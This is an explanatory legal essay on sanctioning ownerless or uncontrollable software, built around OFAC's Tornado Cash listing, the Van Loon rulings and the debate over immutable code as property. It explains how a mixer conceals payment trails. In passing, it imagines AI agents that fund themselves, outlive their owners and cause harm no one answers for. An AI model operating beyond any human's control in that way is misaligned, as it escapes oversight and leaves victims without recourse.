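# How the law should treat autonomous software that no one owns or controls

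## What ownerless software is and how sanctions work

A government can sanction a foreign killer by freezing his bank accounts and forbidding its citizens to do business with him. It is much less clear whether a government can also sanction software that no one owns or controls.

The question became practical in November 2024, when a US appeals court ruled on Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. Writing for a three-judge panel in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) held that the Treasury could not block the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody can alter or remove, because they are not "property". Nine days later, J.P. Koning responded with a thought experiment in Moneyness' *Tornado Cash un-OFAC'ed* (2024). The US can sanction a Russian assassin who poisons Putin's critics, but if the assassin builds a robot with all his skills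 and throws away the keys, the US apparently cannot sanction the robot. Koning thought this made no sense and expected many more such machines, including drones, androids and AI agents.

The machines on that list differ in ways that matter in law. A machine may act without anyone's approval, lack an identifiable owner, or be impossible to change or stop. Each of these properties can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one.

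### Autonomous, ownerless, uncontrollable

An *autonomous agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. It may or may not use an AI model. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a program that collects articles from the web, arranges them into an email newsletter, sends it to subscribers and takes their payments. Nobody approves each issue, but the business still has an owner who can shut it down at any time.

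Suppose the record of who owns the newsletter disappears. As Fagan points out, nothing else has to change, and issues keep going out while payments keep coming in. The newsletter has become an *ownerless agent*, an autonomous agent with no owner or no identifiable one. These two cases differ in law because an unknown owner still has rights and debts. Such an owner may also be hiding on purpose, and Fagan worries about people who cut their visible ties to a profitable program to escape tax. The difference hardly matters to a victim looking for someone to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI that finds its own funding and pays its own server bills. Its owner dies, and it runs for years before causing harm that no one is around to answer for. An agent may also create further agents that no human asked for, a case Fagan takes from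 the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen suggests that no one owns these, while Fagan would use property law to find them an owner.

*Uncontrollable software* is software that no one, including its makers, can alter or switch off. The newsletter is not uncontrollable, even after its ownership papers vanish, because whoever runs the server can switch it off. Something can also be uncontrollable and still have a clear owner. For example, a company that loses radio contact with its satellite still owns the satellite.

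The clearest example of ownerless software is the immutable smart contract. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by a network of independent computers. It runs when someone sends it a transaction, and despite its name, it need not be a legal contract. Its developers may keep the power to change it. If they give up that power, the smart contract becomes *immutable*, meaning no one can alter it, remove it from the blockchain, or regain the power to change it.

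| Example | Acts without approval of each step? | Identifiable owner? | Can anyone change or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agent | Yes | Yes, the company | Yes, the company |
| An agent still running after its owner's death | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, whoever hosts it |
| An immutable smart contract | In part: it follows fixed instructions when a user prompts it | No, on the appeals court's view | No |
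| A robot whose control keys its maker destroyed | Yes | Unclear | Not by command, perhaps by force |

Some of the answers in the table are less certain than they look. The dead owner's agent may well belong to an heir who doesn't know it exists. Koning's robot is harder to classify, because destroying the keys ends the assassin's control but may not end his ownership. A man who drops the only key to his safe down a well still owns the safe. The robot also has a body, which the police can seize or destroy.

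Unlike the other software discussed here, an immutable smart contract makes no choices of its own. Willett stressed that such a program does nothing until a user makes a deposit or enters a key. The court decision that set off this debate concerns this kind of software, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the court's reasoning to an AI agent that does make choices.

### From emergency to delisting

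The main legal basis for U.S. sanctions is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers these sanctions. Officially naming a target is called *designation*, and it comes fairly late in the procedure.

The procedure starts when the President declares a national emergency. Under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in large part from abroad. The President may use the chapter's powers only against that threat and must declare a new emergency before using them against a new one.

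The president then issues an executive order that describes the conduct or status that exposes someone to sanctions. The order leaves the choice of targets to the Treasury, which has delegated it to OFAC. OFAC designated Tornado Cash under two such orders, one from 2015 on malicious cyber activity and one from 2016 on North Korea. Both cover the main wrongdoers and people who give them material support. That breadth mattered because OFAC never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled Tornado Cash. It alleged that the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had laundered stolen money through it.

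OFAC then puts the target on its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. A notice from OFAC (2025) happens to show what the entry for a person looks like beside the entry for a piece of software. Roman Semenov, one of the developers of Tornado Cash, appears with his aliases, date of birth, nationality, passport number and email addresses. The entry for Tornado Cash gives a website, a founding year and dozens of addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. It names no officers and no place of business. (The notice took Tornado Cash off the list. Semenov stayed on.)

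Listing triggers *blocking*, which freezes the target's property. OFAC explains that the target keeps title but loses the use of the property, which no one may transfer, withdraw or deal in without permission. A US bank that holds a target's money must move it to a separate interest-bearing account and report to OFAC within ten business days. Blocking also extends to any company in which listed persons together own half or more, even if the company itself is not listed. Blocking relies on a holder, such as a bank, that can obey the order, and an immutable smart contract has no such holder.

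The ban on dealings restricts people other than the target. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), it binds US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and US companies with their foreign branches. Foreigners may not cause Americans to break the rules, and those who materially support a target risk being listed themselves. Civil liability is strict, so in many cases OFAC can fine a person who had no reason to know that the dealing was illegal. In January 2025, the maximum civil penalty under IEEPA was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violators face up to twenty years in prison. Because enforcing the ban doesn't require the target's cooperation, a listing can harm even a program that never stops running.

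OFAC can make exceptions to the ban by issuing licences. A general licence permits a type of transaction for anyone who meets its conditions, and a specific licence permits a named applicant to carry out a particular transaction. After OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, it reminded users with money stuck in the system that they could apply for licences to withdraw it.

Finally, a target may petition OFAC for removal from the list on the grounds that OFAC had no sufficient basis for the listing or that circumstances have since changed. According to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*, OFAC's online portal for these petitions dates from June 2026. The paperwork is suited to people and companies. For a listed entity, OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* calls for official registration documents and recommends a list of all past and current owners, operators and managers. A representative must show authorization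 from the target, such as a power of attorney.

Ownerless software can provide none of this, since it has no one to sign the power of attorney. If it is also immutable, it cannot change its behaviour, although OFAC describes encouraging such change as the ultimate goal of sanctions. Sanctions therefore fit such software poorly, but the Tornado Cash listing could still be challenged. Six users sued on their own behalf, and OFAC removed the entry four months after they won their appeal.

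### A person, some property, and an interest

The statute lets the President block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". This power applies only if there is a foreign country or national, there is property, and the country or national has an interest in that property.

OFAC can block only property in which a foreign national has an interest, because IEEPA gives the President power over property based on whose it is. It does not give him a general power to punish foreigners or outlaw objects. If a foreign assassin has an account at a bank in New York, OFAC can block it because the account is property and he has an interest in it as the depositor. OFAC cannot block his American neighbour's account at the same bank, because the assassin has no interest in it. It also cannot block the Russian language, even though the assassin uses it in his work,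 because a language is nobody's property.

OFAC has always read the three conditions broadly. Its rules count any partnership, association, group or other organisation as an entity. An interest may be of any kind, direct or indirect. Property ranges from bullion to patents and includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". For Tornado Cash, OFAC identified the entity as an organisation that worked through a decentralised autonomous organisation (*DAO*), a group that governs a project by token votes recorded on a blockchain. It treated the smart contracts as the property and the profit that the organisation supposedly drew from them as the interest.

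The users who sued disputed all three points. The appeals court decided whether the code was property, but not whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the code.

### How a mixer hides a payment

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service or program that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. People use mixers because blockchains are public. Anyone can look up every payment on Ethereum, including the sending address, the receiving address and the amount. The addresses carry no names, but anyone who connects an address to a person can also see that person's other payments from it.

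Each Tornado Cash pool is a smart contract that accepts deposits of one fixed size. A user who wants to move 100 ether (the currency of Ethereum) sends it to the 100-ether pool and receives a secret key. Later the user submits the key with a new address, and the contract checks the key and sends 100 ether to that address. The public record shows a deposit from one address and a withdrawal to another, with nothing to connect them. The deposit size is fixed because otherwise anyone could match a deposit of 137 ether to a withdrawal of 137 ether.

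How well this works depends on how many people use it. If only one person has put money in the pool, any withdrawal must be hers. If *n* users each deposit the same amount, an observer who guesses blindly at the source of a withdrawal has a 1/*n* chance of being right. With five users, that chance is one in five. If three of them had not deposited, it would be one in two.

These odds are the best a user can hope for. An observer who sees a deposit at noon and a withdrawal at five past, or who recognises the receiving address from an earlier payment, can do better than guess. Still, the arithmetic explains why honest users give cover to thieves, whether they mean to or not, and why a government can make a mixer less effective by scaring users away, without changing its code.

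Every withdrawal costs a network fee in ether, but a fresh address holds none. If the user sends ether to it from an old wallet, the transfer appears on the public record and can reveal who the user is. A *relayer* is a third party who avoids this problem by submitting the withdrawal and paying the network fee in return for a cut. In Willett's simplified example, the network fee is 1 ether and the relayer charges 2, so a user who deposited 100 receives 97 at the new address. The relayer never has custody of the user's money, because the program will send the rest only to the address that the user chose.

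Relayers are run by people, and some users do without them. To appear in Tornado Cash's registry, a relayer has to lock up some TORN, the project's token. For most relayed withdrawals, the registry collects a fee that goes to TORN holders who have locked up their tokens in order to vote. The registry is a smart contract that people can still change, unlike the pools. The name "Tornado Cash" therefore covers programs that no one controls, programs that people do control, and the people who earn money through them.

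### Three meanings of "safe harbour"

Koning ended his thought experiment by asking readers of Moneyness whether there was any good reason to give "legal safe harbor" to machines that no one owns or controls. A safe harbour is protection from a legal power or liability. In this debate the phrase can refer to three different protections, and people who favour one may well reject the others.

Congress wrote the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977 in terms of property, so its wording does not cover a program that no one can own. Congress left this gap without deciding that such programs deserved protection. Judge Willett wrote of the statute's "blind spots" and said that fixing them was not a court's job.

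It can also mean an exemption for developers, so that people do not become liable merely by writing or publishing code. This protects people and leaves open what the government may do about the program. IEEPA already has a few protections for people, though none was made for programmers. The President may not use the act to regulate the import or export of information and informational materials, except for items under certain export controls. The act also shields anyone who acts in good faith to comply with sanctions, such as a bank that freezes an account on OFAC's orders.

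The most far-reaching sense is immunity for the software itself, meaning that no authority may list or block it, whatever the statute provides. Such immunity would not protect the software's makers, and the gap in IEEPA did not protect them either. US prosecutors had charged Semenov and another Tornado Cash developer, Roman Storm, with money laundering the year before the appeals court ruled, and the ruling concerned only the code. Koning's question reads most naturally as one about immunity, but the court left a gap in IEEPA, which Congress can close by amending the act.

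## The Tornado Cash ruling that immutable code is not property

### The ceremony and the two designations

The developers who put Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019 could rewrite its pools until they gave up that power in 2020. Willett describes a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty smart contracts, including the pools, were immutable.

The developers announced the DAO and its token, TORN, only after that, so the DAO never had control of the pools. Its voters can start new projects and change some optional features. Most TORN holders have never taken the steps needed to vote. These facts later caused difficulty for OFAC, which presented the DAO as the organisation behind the mixer.

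OFAC designated Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, listing its website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), states that more than $7 billion had been laundered through the mixer since 2019, including over $455 million that the Lazarus Group had stolen in a single heist. Brian Nelson, the under secretary responsible for sanctions, complained that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" on launderers. By 2022, nobody could add controls to the pools, so a complaint that would be fair about a bank did not apply to them. At most, the people who ran the website or the relayer registry could have turned away customers who came through them.

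Six users sued in Texas a month later. One, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to give money to Ukraine without drawing the attention of Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, began using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency dealings to his home address. Coin Center, which lobbies on cryptocurrency policy, and three other plaintiffs filed their own *Complaint* (2022) in Florida in October.

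On 8 November, while both suits were pending, OFAC withdrew the designation and issued a new one. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022) cites support for North Korea as an additional ground and calls Tornado Cash "an entity that provides virtual currency mixing services". OFAC defined that entity as the founders, the other developers and the DAO. According to the law firm Willkie (2022), OFAC also said that it had not designated any of these people individually.

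Accounts differ on how many addresses the new listing covered. Willett gives 53 Ethereum addresses. The Florida judge counted 91 addresses, which is consistent with the 90 Ethereum addresses and one website that OFAC later removed from the list. The total did not affect the appeal, because the users contested only the immutable contracts.

### The Treasury wins in Texas

In August 2023, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas issued the first ruling, in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*, deciding for the government on every claim. He wrote that in national security matters, an agency's application of its own regulations must prevail unless it is "plainly inconsistent" with them. He therefore asked whether OFAC had plainly broken its own broad definitions, rather than whether the pools were property in the ordinary sense.

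Pitman found that Tornado Cash was an entity because OFAC's definition includes an "association", which in ordinary English is a body of people who have combined for a common purpose. The founders, developers and DAO had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and worked out how to pay relayers. The users objected in their *Tornado Cash Summary Judgment Reply* (2023) that OFAC's description of the group included anyone who held a TORN token, even people who had never agreed to anything. Pitman accepted the government's comparison with a company, which exists even though many of its shareholders never vote.

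On property, Pitman relied on the words "contracts of any nature whatsoever" in OFAC's definition. He classed the pools as *unilateral contracts*, in which one side makes an open offer that anyone can accept by doing what it asks. A poster promising $50 for the return of a lost cat is one such offer. In his view, Tornado Cash had made a similar offer by publishing its code and advertising what the code could do.

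The users had compared a smart contract to a vending machine to show that it works without human help. Pitman used the comparison against them, reasoning that a person who puts a coin in a vending machine still makes a contract.

The remaining question was whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools, and Pitman found that it did because of the fees. About 84 percent of transactions went through relayers, and these transactions brought TORN to the DAO. He relied on another appeals court's ruling that Hamas had an interest in the property of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity that raised money for it, because Hamas stood to receive the proceeds.

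The users replied that a power company profits from hot weather, when people turn on their air conditioning, but has no property interest in the weather. Pitman answered that the company does own the equipment it uses to produce and transmit power. If the pools are like power lines, OFAC can block them as part of the business. But the pools are more like the weather in one respect, because the DAO could not shut them down the way a power company can shut down its lines.

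The users' free-speech claims failed too. Pitman held that people have a right to give money to causes they support, but not a right to do it through a service of their choice. Programmers could still study the code and teach with it, as long as they didn't use it for transactions. In October 2023 Judge T. Kent Wetherell rejected Coin Center's claims in Florida on similar grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* reproduces much of his opinion.

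### How the appeals court reached the opposite result

The Texas users appealed only on the limits of OFAC's statutory power. On 26 November 2024 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed Pitman's decision, ruling only on whether the immutable contracts were property.

**Deference.** Between the two rulings, the Supreme Court changed how judges review agencies. For forty years, under the *Chevron* case, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. The law firm Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) called *Van Loon* one of the first appeals decisions to review OFAC's authority under the new rule.

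The change probably mattered less than it seems. IEEPA expressly lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions", and *Loper Bright* itself allows Congress to give an agency the power to define a term, so the Treasury had a respectable argument that OFAC's definition of property still counted. Willett did not settle the point. He argued that the pools fell outside both the ordinary meaning of property and OFAC's definition, so the government would have lost before this panel even if the definition had controlled.

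**Ownership.** IEEPA does not define property, so Willett turned to dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed the act. One of them defines property as "everything which is or may be the subject of ownership", and the government's brief described it similarly. Willett wrote that an owner must have "some dominion" over a thing, though not complete control, and that an essential part of dominion is the right to exclude others.

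Nobody, including the developers and OFAC, can keep anyone out of the pools, so North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force. But an American could become liable for receiving ether from Tornado Cash that he had never asked for, because Ethereum lets a sender pay any address without the recipient's agreement.

The government argued that OFAC's definition is broad because it ends with "any other property". Willett replied that everything on the list, from bullion to insurance policies, is something people can own, and that the general words at the end have to be read in that light. He also rejected a comparison with patents and copyrights, which are intangible and can earn money, because they have owners. The pools paid Tornado Cash nothing, since the relayer fees came through the separate registry, and the government had not shown that any of the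 TORN holders who received those fees was foreign.

That passage contradicts Pitman's account of the fees and comes close to deciding the question of interest, which Willett elsewhere leaves open. The government would need better evidence about who receives the money if it tried the same argument again.

A contract needs at least two parties. If someone operated the mixer, a customer could send ether to the operator, who would accept it, mix it and return it as agreed. A person who sends ether to an immutable pool has no second party to contract with. Willett distinguished the pools from a vending machine, which has an owner who can change the stock, unplug the machine or take it away. The owner can withdraw the offer to sell snacks by switching the machine off, but Tornado Cash cannot "unplug" the pools.

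A vending machine can make a sale without a human present, as Pitman said, but someone must be on the other side of the bargain, as Willett said. They disagreed about whether the developers' original offer, if there was one, still stood after 2020. Willett held that the developers had revoked any offer by making the code immutable, which is hard to accept. People normally revoke an offer by letting others know that they no longer want to deal on those terms, and the developers had made sure that anyone could use the pools on the same terms forever. A more convincing argument is that they were no longer party to the bargain, because after the ceremony they had nothing left to perform and no way to refuse a customer. The result is the same either way, since Willett also required that a person be able to own a contract before OFAC can block it.

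The government's last argument was that the pools were a service, which it defined as a useful act done for someone else, usually for a fee. Willett preferred a legal dictionary's description of a service as a commodity in the form of "human effort", which the pools don't involve. He considered them tools for providing a service rather than the service itself. He added that a right to a service isn't ownership of whatever provides it. A client, for example, may have a right to a lawyer's work but doesn't own the lawyer.

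### What the court left open

Pitman had found that Tornado Cash was an entity with an interest in the pools, and the panel neither approved nor rejected those findings. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) described the users' victory as limited because the court left the designation of Tornado Cash itself in place.

The panel also did not rule on mutable contracts, which people can still change, such as the relayer registry, although Sidley told its clients that the court had upheld the sanctions on them. Willett observed only that developers can disconnect a mutable contract and that such contracts are, in that sense, "capable of being owned". This suggests he would have counted them as property, but OFAC would still have had to show that a foreign person or organisation had an interest in them.

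The ruling also did not concern the ether inside the pools. Almeida and two of the other users said some of their ether was stuck there, and they originally sued over that loss too but later let the claim drop. Ether is property on almost any view. If the Lazarus Group has a deposit in a pool, nothing in Willett's reasoning prevents OFAC from declaring it blocked, but again, no holder could freeze it.

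### Abandoned property

If a man leaves an old sofa on the pavement because he no longer wants it, he gives up his ownership under the common law, and the first passer-by who carries it home becomes the new owner. Until then nobody owns the sofa, but it is still the kind of thing people can own. The dictionary definition that Willett quoted covers it, since that definition includes whatever "may be" the subject of ownership.

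The developers' decision to give up the pools is therefore not enough to support the ruling. It must also be impossible for anyone else to take control of them. *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), by the law firm Venable, summarises the answer to Pitman's comparison as being that a vending machine has an owner and the smart contracts do not. But a vending machine abandoned in a field has no owner either, and it is still property. Willett's argument works because he adds that nobody can regain control of a smart contract once it becomes immutable.

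The ruling is thus more about uncontrollable software than ownerless software. Fagan's newsletter program, still running after its ownership papers have vanished, would be property under Willett's test, because whoever runs the server could take it over and shut everyone else out. Koning's robot would probably be property too, because anyone able to capture it could lock it in a warehouse.

This would not necessarily allow OFAC to block the robot. IEEPA requires that some foreign country or national have an interest in the property, and the assassin may have none if he has abandoned the robot and gets nothing from its work. An abandoned machine might therefore fall outside the statute even though it is property. That depends on how small an interest can be, which the appeals court did not decide. Pitman would have accepted the expectation of future revenue as an interest.

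A more serious objection is that ownership normally depends on rights, while Willett often writes about power. If a company still owns a satellite it can no longer steer, a developer could still own a program after losing all control of it. Willett's best defence is that the Tornado Cash developers gave up the power to exclude people and also had no recognised right to exclude them. No judge could have granted them an order that would keep a stranger out of the pools.

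That reply works for the pools themselves but leaves harder cases open. Willett agreed that copyrights are property, and programmers generally hold copyright in the original code they write, even when they release it under an open-source licence. He did not discuss whether OFAC could block a foreign programmer's copyright. Blocking it would do little, because the pools would keep running no matter who held the copyright.

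### Human effort and AI agents

The opinion's discussion of services could cause trouble if courts applied it to AI. Suppose a sanctioned bank pays to have a contract translated. A human translator would be providing a service, but if an AI agent did the work alone, no human effort would go into the translation, so it would not be a service under a literal reading of Willett's definition. The government's definition would cover both translations, since each is a useful act done for someone else.

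The problem is easy to solve for most agents and difficult only for those that no one owns or controls. When a translation company uses an AI agent, the company provides the service and the agent is its tool, as Willett said of mixing software. People at the company chose the software, found the customers and set the price, which is enough human effort.

A court might not treat such an agent like the pools, which work only when a user prompts them. An agent that looks for customers, negotiates a fee and decides how to do the job is much less like a mop. The dictionary phrase also dates from a time when people supplied skill and advice, and no one in the case had reason to ask whether the phrase should cover machines that do so. A judge facing the question directly could easily treat "human" as a description of how services used to work rather than a requirement.

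Even if that argument succeeded, it would help an agent little, because services are only one kind of property. The agent's program usually runs on a computer that someone can switch off, and any money it earns is ordinary property. OFAC would still have to find a foreign person with an interest in that property, but its case would not fail simply because a machine had done the work.

### The delisting and the final judgment

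The panel sent the case back to Pitman with instructions to rule for the users. According to Venable, the Treasury did not appeal. On 18 March 2025, before Pitman had entered judgment, the Treasury asked him to pause the case, as the law firm Paul Hastings reports in *A Whirlwind of Change*.

Three days later OFAC removed the whole Tornado Cash entry from the list, including the contracts that the appeals court had not ruled on. It also dropped the cybercrime ground from Roman Semenov's listing, leaving only the one connected with North Korea. The Treasury warned that it would "continue to monitor closely" any transactions that might benefit hackers or North Korea (quoted in WorldECR, 2025).

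That same day, government lawyers filed a two-page notice in Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) argued that the case was now moot, meaning that the court no longer had a live dispute to decide. The users disagreed. An agency that can end a lawsuit by withdrawing a decision may be free to make the same decision again after the case ends. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* (2025) reports that Paul Grewal, the chief legal officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, publicly objected that the Treasury had given no assurance that it would not relist Tornado Cash.

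On 24 March the users asked Pitman to declare the designation unlawful despite the delisting. The appeals court had directed him to enter a judgment in line with its findings, as DL News noted, but the two sides disagreed about what that now required. At the end of April he sided with the users. Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al* records that he permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions. This stopped OFAC from reviving the old designation at will, which the delisting alone had not done. The judgment did not settle the questions about entities and interests, and OFAC might still try a new listing of the people, the tokens and the contracts that someone can change.

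Coin Center's case ended in the summer. Coin Center had appealed Wetherell's decision to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, and for a while it looked as though two appeals courts might give opposite answers. In July 2025 the parties jointly asked the court to end the case, though they still disagreed about why it was over. The government considered the appeal moot because OFAC had withdrawn the designation. The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025) reports that Coin Center considered it moot only once the Texas judgment became final and the government could no longer appeal it. On that view, the court's ruling against the Treasury protected users, rather than the Treasury's decision to withdraw the designation.

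The Eleventh Circuit granted the request on 3 July. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* explains that the court also vacated Wetherell's 2023 decision, the last ruling in the government's favour, and that the criminal cases against the developers were unaffected. The Fifth Circuit's opinion is the only appeals ruling to come out of the Tornado Cash listing, and it binds federal trial courts in three states. Unless Congress amends IEEPA, the Treasury remains free to argue elsewhere that immutable code is property.

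## The case for leaving the software alone

Some lawyers, programmers and privacy advocates think Congress should not amend IEEPA to cover software no one owns. They accept that OFAC may sanction a hacker, the business that launders his money, and the property of both, but they want its power to stop there. The fullest statement of this view is Coin Center's *What is and what is not a sanctionable entity*, written the week after the first Tornado Cash designation in August 2022. The Texas plaintiffs made several of the same arguments, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concentrated on free speech.

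### A tool without an operator

Three months before OFAC listed Tornado Cash, it listed another mixer, Blender.io, and Coin Center had no objection. Blender was a business whose customers sent bitcoin to addresses that its operators controlled. The operators mixed the coins and sent back the same amount minus a fee. They could have turned a customer away, changed their methods or closed down. The bitcoin addresses on OFAC's list belonged to them much as a company's bank accounts belong to it.

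OFAC announced the Tornado Cash listing in almost the same words. Coin Center thought this wording obscured a basic difference between the "Tornado Cash Entity", meaning whoever ran the website and collected donations, and the "Tornado Cash Application", meaning the pools. It was willing to accept that OFAC might lawfully list the entity, but the entity had no more power over the pools than anyone else. Coin Center wrote that the pools were no more the entity's property than the screwdriver in every American's toolbox is the property of its inventor, Henry Phillips.

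The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another Treasury office, which enforces the rules against money laundering, had already made a similar distinction in its 2019 guidance on anonymity services. Under that guidance, a business that accepts money and passes it on in a way that hides its source is a money transmitter, but someone who only supplies anonymising software is not. FinCEN's guidance doesn't bind OFAC, but it shows that the distinction existed before the cryptocurrency industry used it to defend Tornado Cash.

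However, a screwdriver works just as well if nobody else owns one, whereas users of a mixer need other deposits to hide their funds among. Honest users of Tornado Cash therefore helped the Lazarus Group hide its money. Coin Center could answer that people who use encrypted messaging also give cover to criminals who use it. That is a fair point, but the question then becomes how much privacy is worth, and calling the pools a tool doesn't settle that.

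The people around the pools also mattered more than Coin Center suggested when it later called the DAO's work "non-essential". Most transactions went through relayers, and the DAO could change the relayer registry. Sanctions limited to people can therefore still do a good deal. If OFAC had listed only the registry and the people behind it, it would have made the mixer much less convenient for Americans without touching the pools.

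Governments do restrict tools, from lock picks to machine guns, but normally under laws written about those tools. IEEPA is a law about the property of foreigners. The argument that the software is a tool is therefore a good reason to think OFAC used the wrong statute, but a weaker reason to think Congress shouldn't pass a law about this kind of software.

### Nobody to file the petition

Coin Center read OFAC's rules as letting only a listed party petition for removal, on behalf of itself or its property. The pools could not petition, and the people who wanted to use them were not on the list, so nobody could ask OFAC to reconsider. Coin Center argued that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which generally requires notice, a hearing and a neutral decision-maker when the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

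OFAC can get things wrong, and a correct listing can go out of date. Blender's operators could try to show that they were American, that OFAC had the facts wrong, or that they had stopped serving criminals. But if North Korea's hackers abandoned a mixer that no one owns for a better one, leaving only honest users behind, the program would be unchanged and the reason for listing it would be gone, yet no one would have a right to bring this to OFAC's attention.

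Coin Center expected the government to argue that OFAC reviews its evidence internally before it lists anyone, and that warning a target in advance would give it time to move its money. It also expected the government to say that any American who loses access to something can apply for a licence afterwards, so the loss may be only temporary. Coin Center called this a strong argument in ordinary cases. When OFAC lists a foreign bank, for instance, the bank can dismiss its criminal directors and work with OFAC to release innocent customers' money. The pools have no directors to dismiss and no staff for OFAC to work with, so a ban on using them could last forever.

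Later events weaken the objection. Coin Center itself expected that users whom OFAC had not listed could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies. Six users sued and won. The courts were able to correct OFAC's mistake, although it took them more than two years.

The users won because IEEPA didn't cover the pools. If Congress extended the act to ownerless software, a future user could no longer make that argument and would have to persuade a judge that OFAC had misjudged the evidence, which is much harder in a national security case. Congress could address this in the same amendment by letting affected users petition OFAC. The petition argument is an objection to OFAC's procedure, so it supports improving that procedure at least as well as it supports leaving the software alone.

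### Lawful users

After the listing, the Texas plaintiff Tyler Almeida could not legally use Tornado Cash for another donation to Ukraine, although neither he nor the people he was helping had anything to do with North Korea. The listing barred Americans from using a particular method of payment, whoever they were paying, whereas an ordinary sanction bars them from dealing with a particular person.

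It is hard to know how many users were like Almeida. The Treasury said $7 billion had been laundered, but Coin Center pointed out that this was all the money that had passed through the mixer. Coin Center put the criminal share at about 30 percent, or roughly $2.1 billion. Some of the other 70 percent may also have been criminal, since investigators can count only the crimes they have traced. But the Treasury's figure was certainly wrong, because it counted every user's money as laundered.

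Some users also had money in the pools when the ban began, and withdrawing it was now illegal. The government could say they had lost nothing because they still owned their ether. Coin Center compared them to a rancher who still owns his cows but can't do much with them, because he will go to jail if he moves them out of the barn.

Soon after the listing, someone used Tornado Cash to send small amounts of ether to well-known people, who hadn't asked for it and couldn't refuse it. In September 2022, OFAC said that its rules technically applied to such transfers, but that it would not prioritise enforcement against recipients who were late in reporting them. This was sensible, but it left the recipients relying on the agency's choice of priorities.

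Defenders of the listing can reply that sanctions always hurt bystanders. Americans with accounts at a sanctioned foreign bank lose access to their savings, but few people conclude that OFAC should never sanction a bank. Pitman's view that donors have no right to a particular payment service supports this reply. OFAC can also reduce the harm through licences. A general licence to withdraw old deposits would have freed the trapped money without allowing new deposits.

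Coin Center also feared that OFAC could list PGP, a program for encrypting email, or even the whole of Bitcoin, and then use licences to decide which Americans could use it. That goes further than the theory OFAC defended in court, which depended on an organisation that supposedly profited from the pools. OFAC would struggle to find such an organisation behind Bitcoin. The more realistic worry is that OFAC could make the same case against many smaller projects that have a token and a few foreign developers.

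### Publishing code and running it

In the 1990s EFF represented Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and won a ruling that source code is speech under the First Amendment. It took up the issue again in 2022 for Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had taken down the Tornado Cash code after OFAC's listing, and Green reposted a copy for research and teaching. According to Coin Center, GitHub also closed the accounts of several developers whom OFAC had not named.

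The government answers that OFAC banned people from using the pools but left them free to publish the code. OFAC confirmed in September 2022 that Americans could copy the code, post it online and teach with it. Coin Center had disputed this distinction in August, arguing that anyone can copy the code to a new address in minutes, so a ban on particular addresses would be pointless unless it scared people away from the whole class of software. It quoted a Treasury official who had told the *Financial Times* that the listing was meant to inhibit Tornado Cash "or any sort of reconstituted versions of it".

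This inference is weaker than it looks. A copy of the mixer starts with an empty pool, so the first person to deposit money has no other users to hide among. OFAC could therefore hope to drive users out of the existing pool without caring who publishes the code. The official was also talking about versions that continue to operate, which suggests that the Treasury wanted to stop people from running mixers rather than from writing about them. GitHub seems to have made its removals out of caution, because it faced strict liability and didn't want to test what the sanctions allowed. Still, the removals harmed programmers whose work disappeared from the internet, even if nobody in government intended it.

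Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, answered the speech argument in the online journal *Lawfare* by comparing Tornado Cash to a golem, a clay creature in Jewish legend that acts on its own. Coin Center's *Tornado Cash is no "golem"* replies that the pools do nothing until a person uses them. On this view, the user is responsible rather than the software, just as a man who buries $500 in his garden is responsible, rather than his shovel, if hiding the money is illegal.

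Coin Center agreed with Farrell and Schneier that the government may regulate what people do with code, even when it couldn't stop them from publishing it. But it objected that OFAC had banned all Americans from using the pools for any purpose, including anonymous donations to political causes. Civil rights groups won the right to associate anonymously by resisting segregationist states' demands for their membership lists, and Coin Center thought a ban on private donations threatened the same right.

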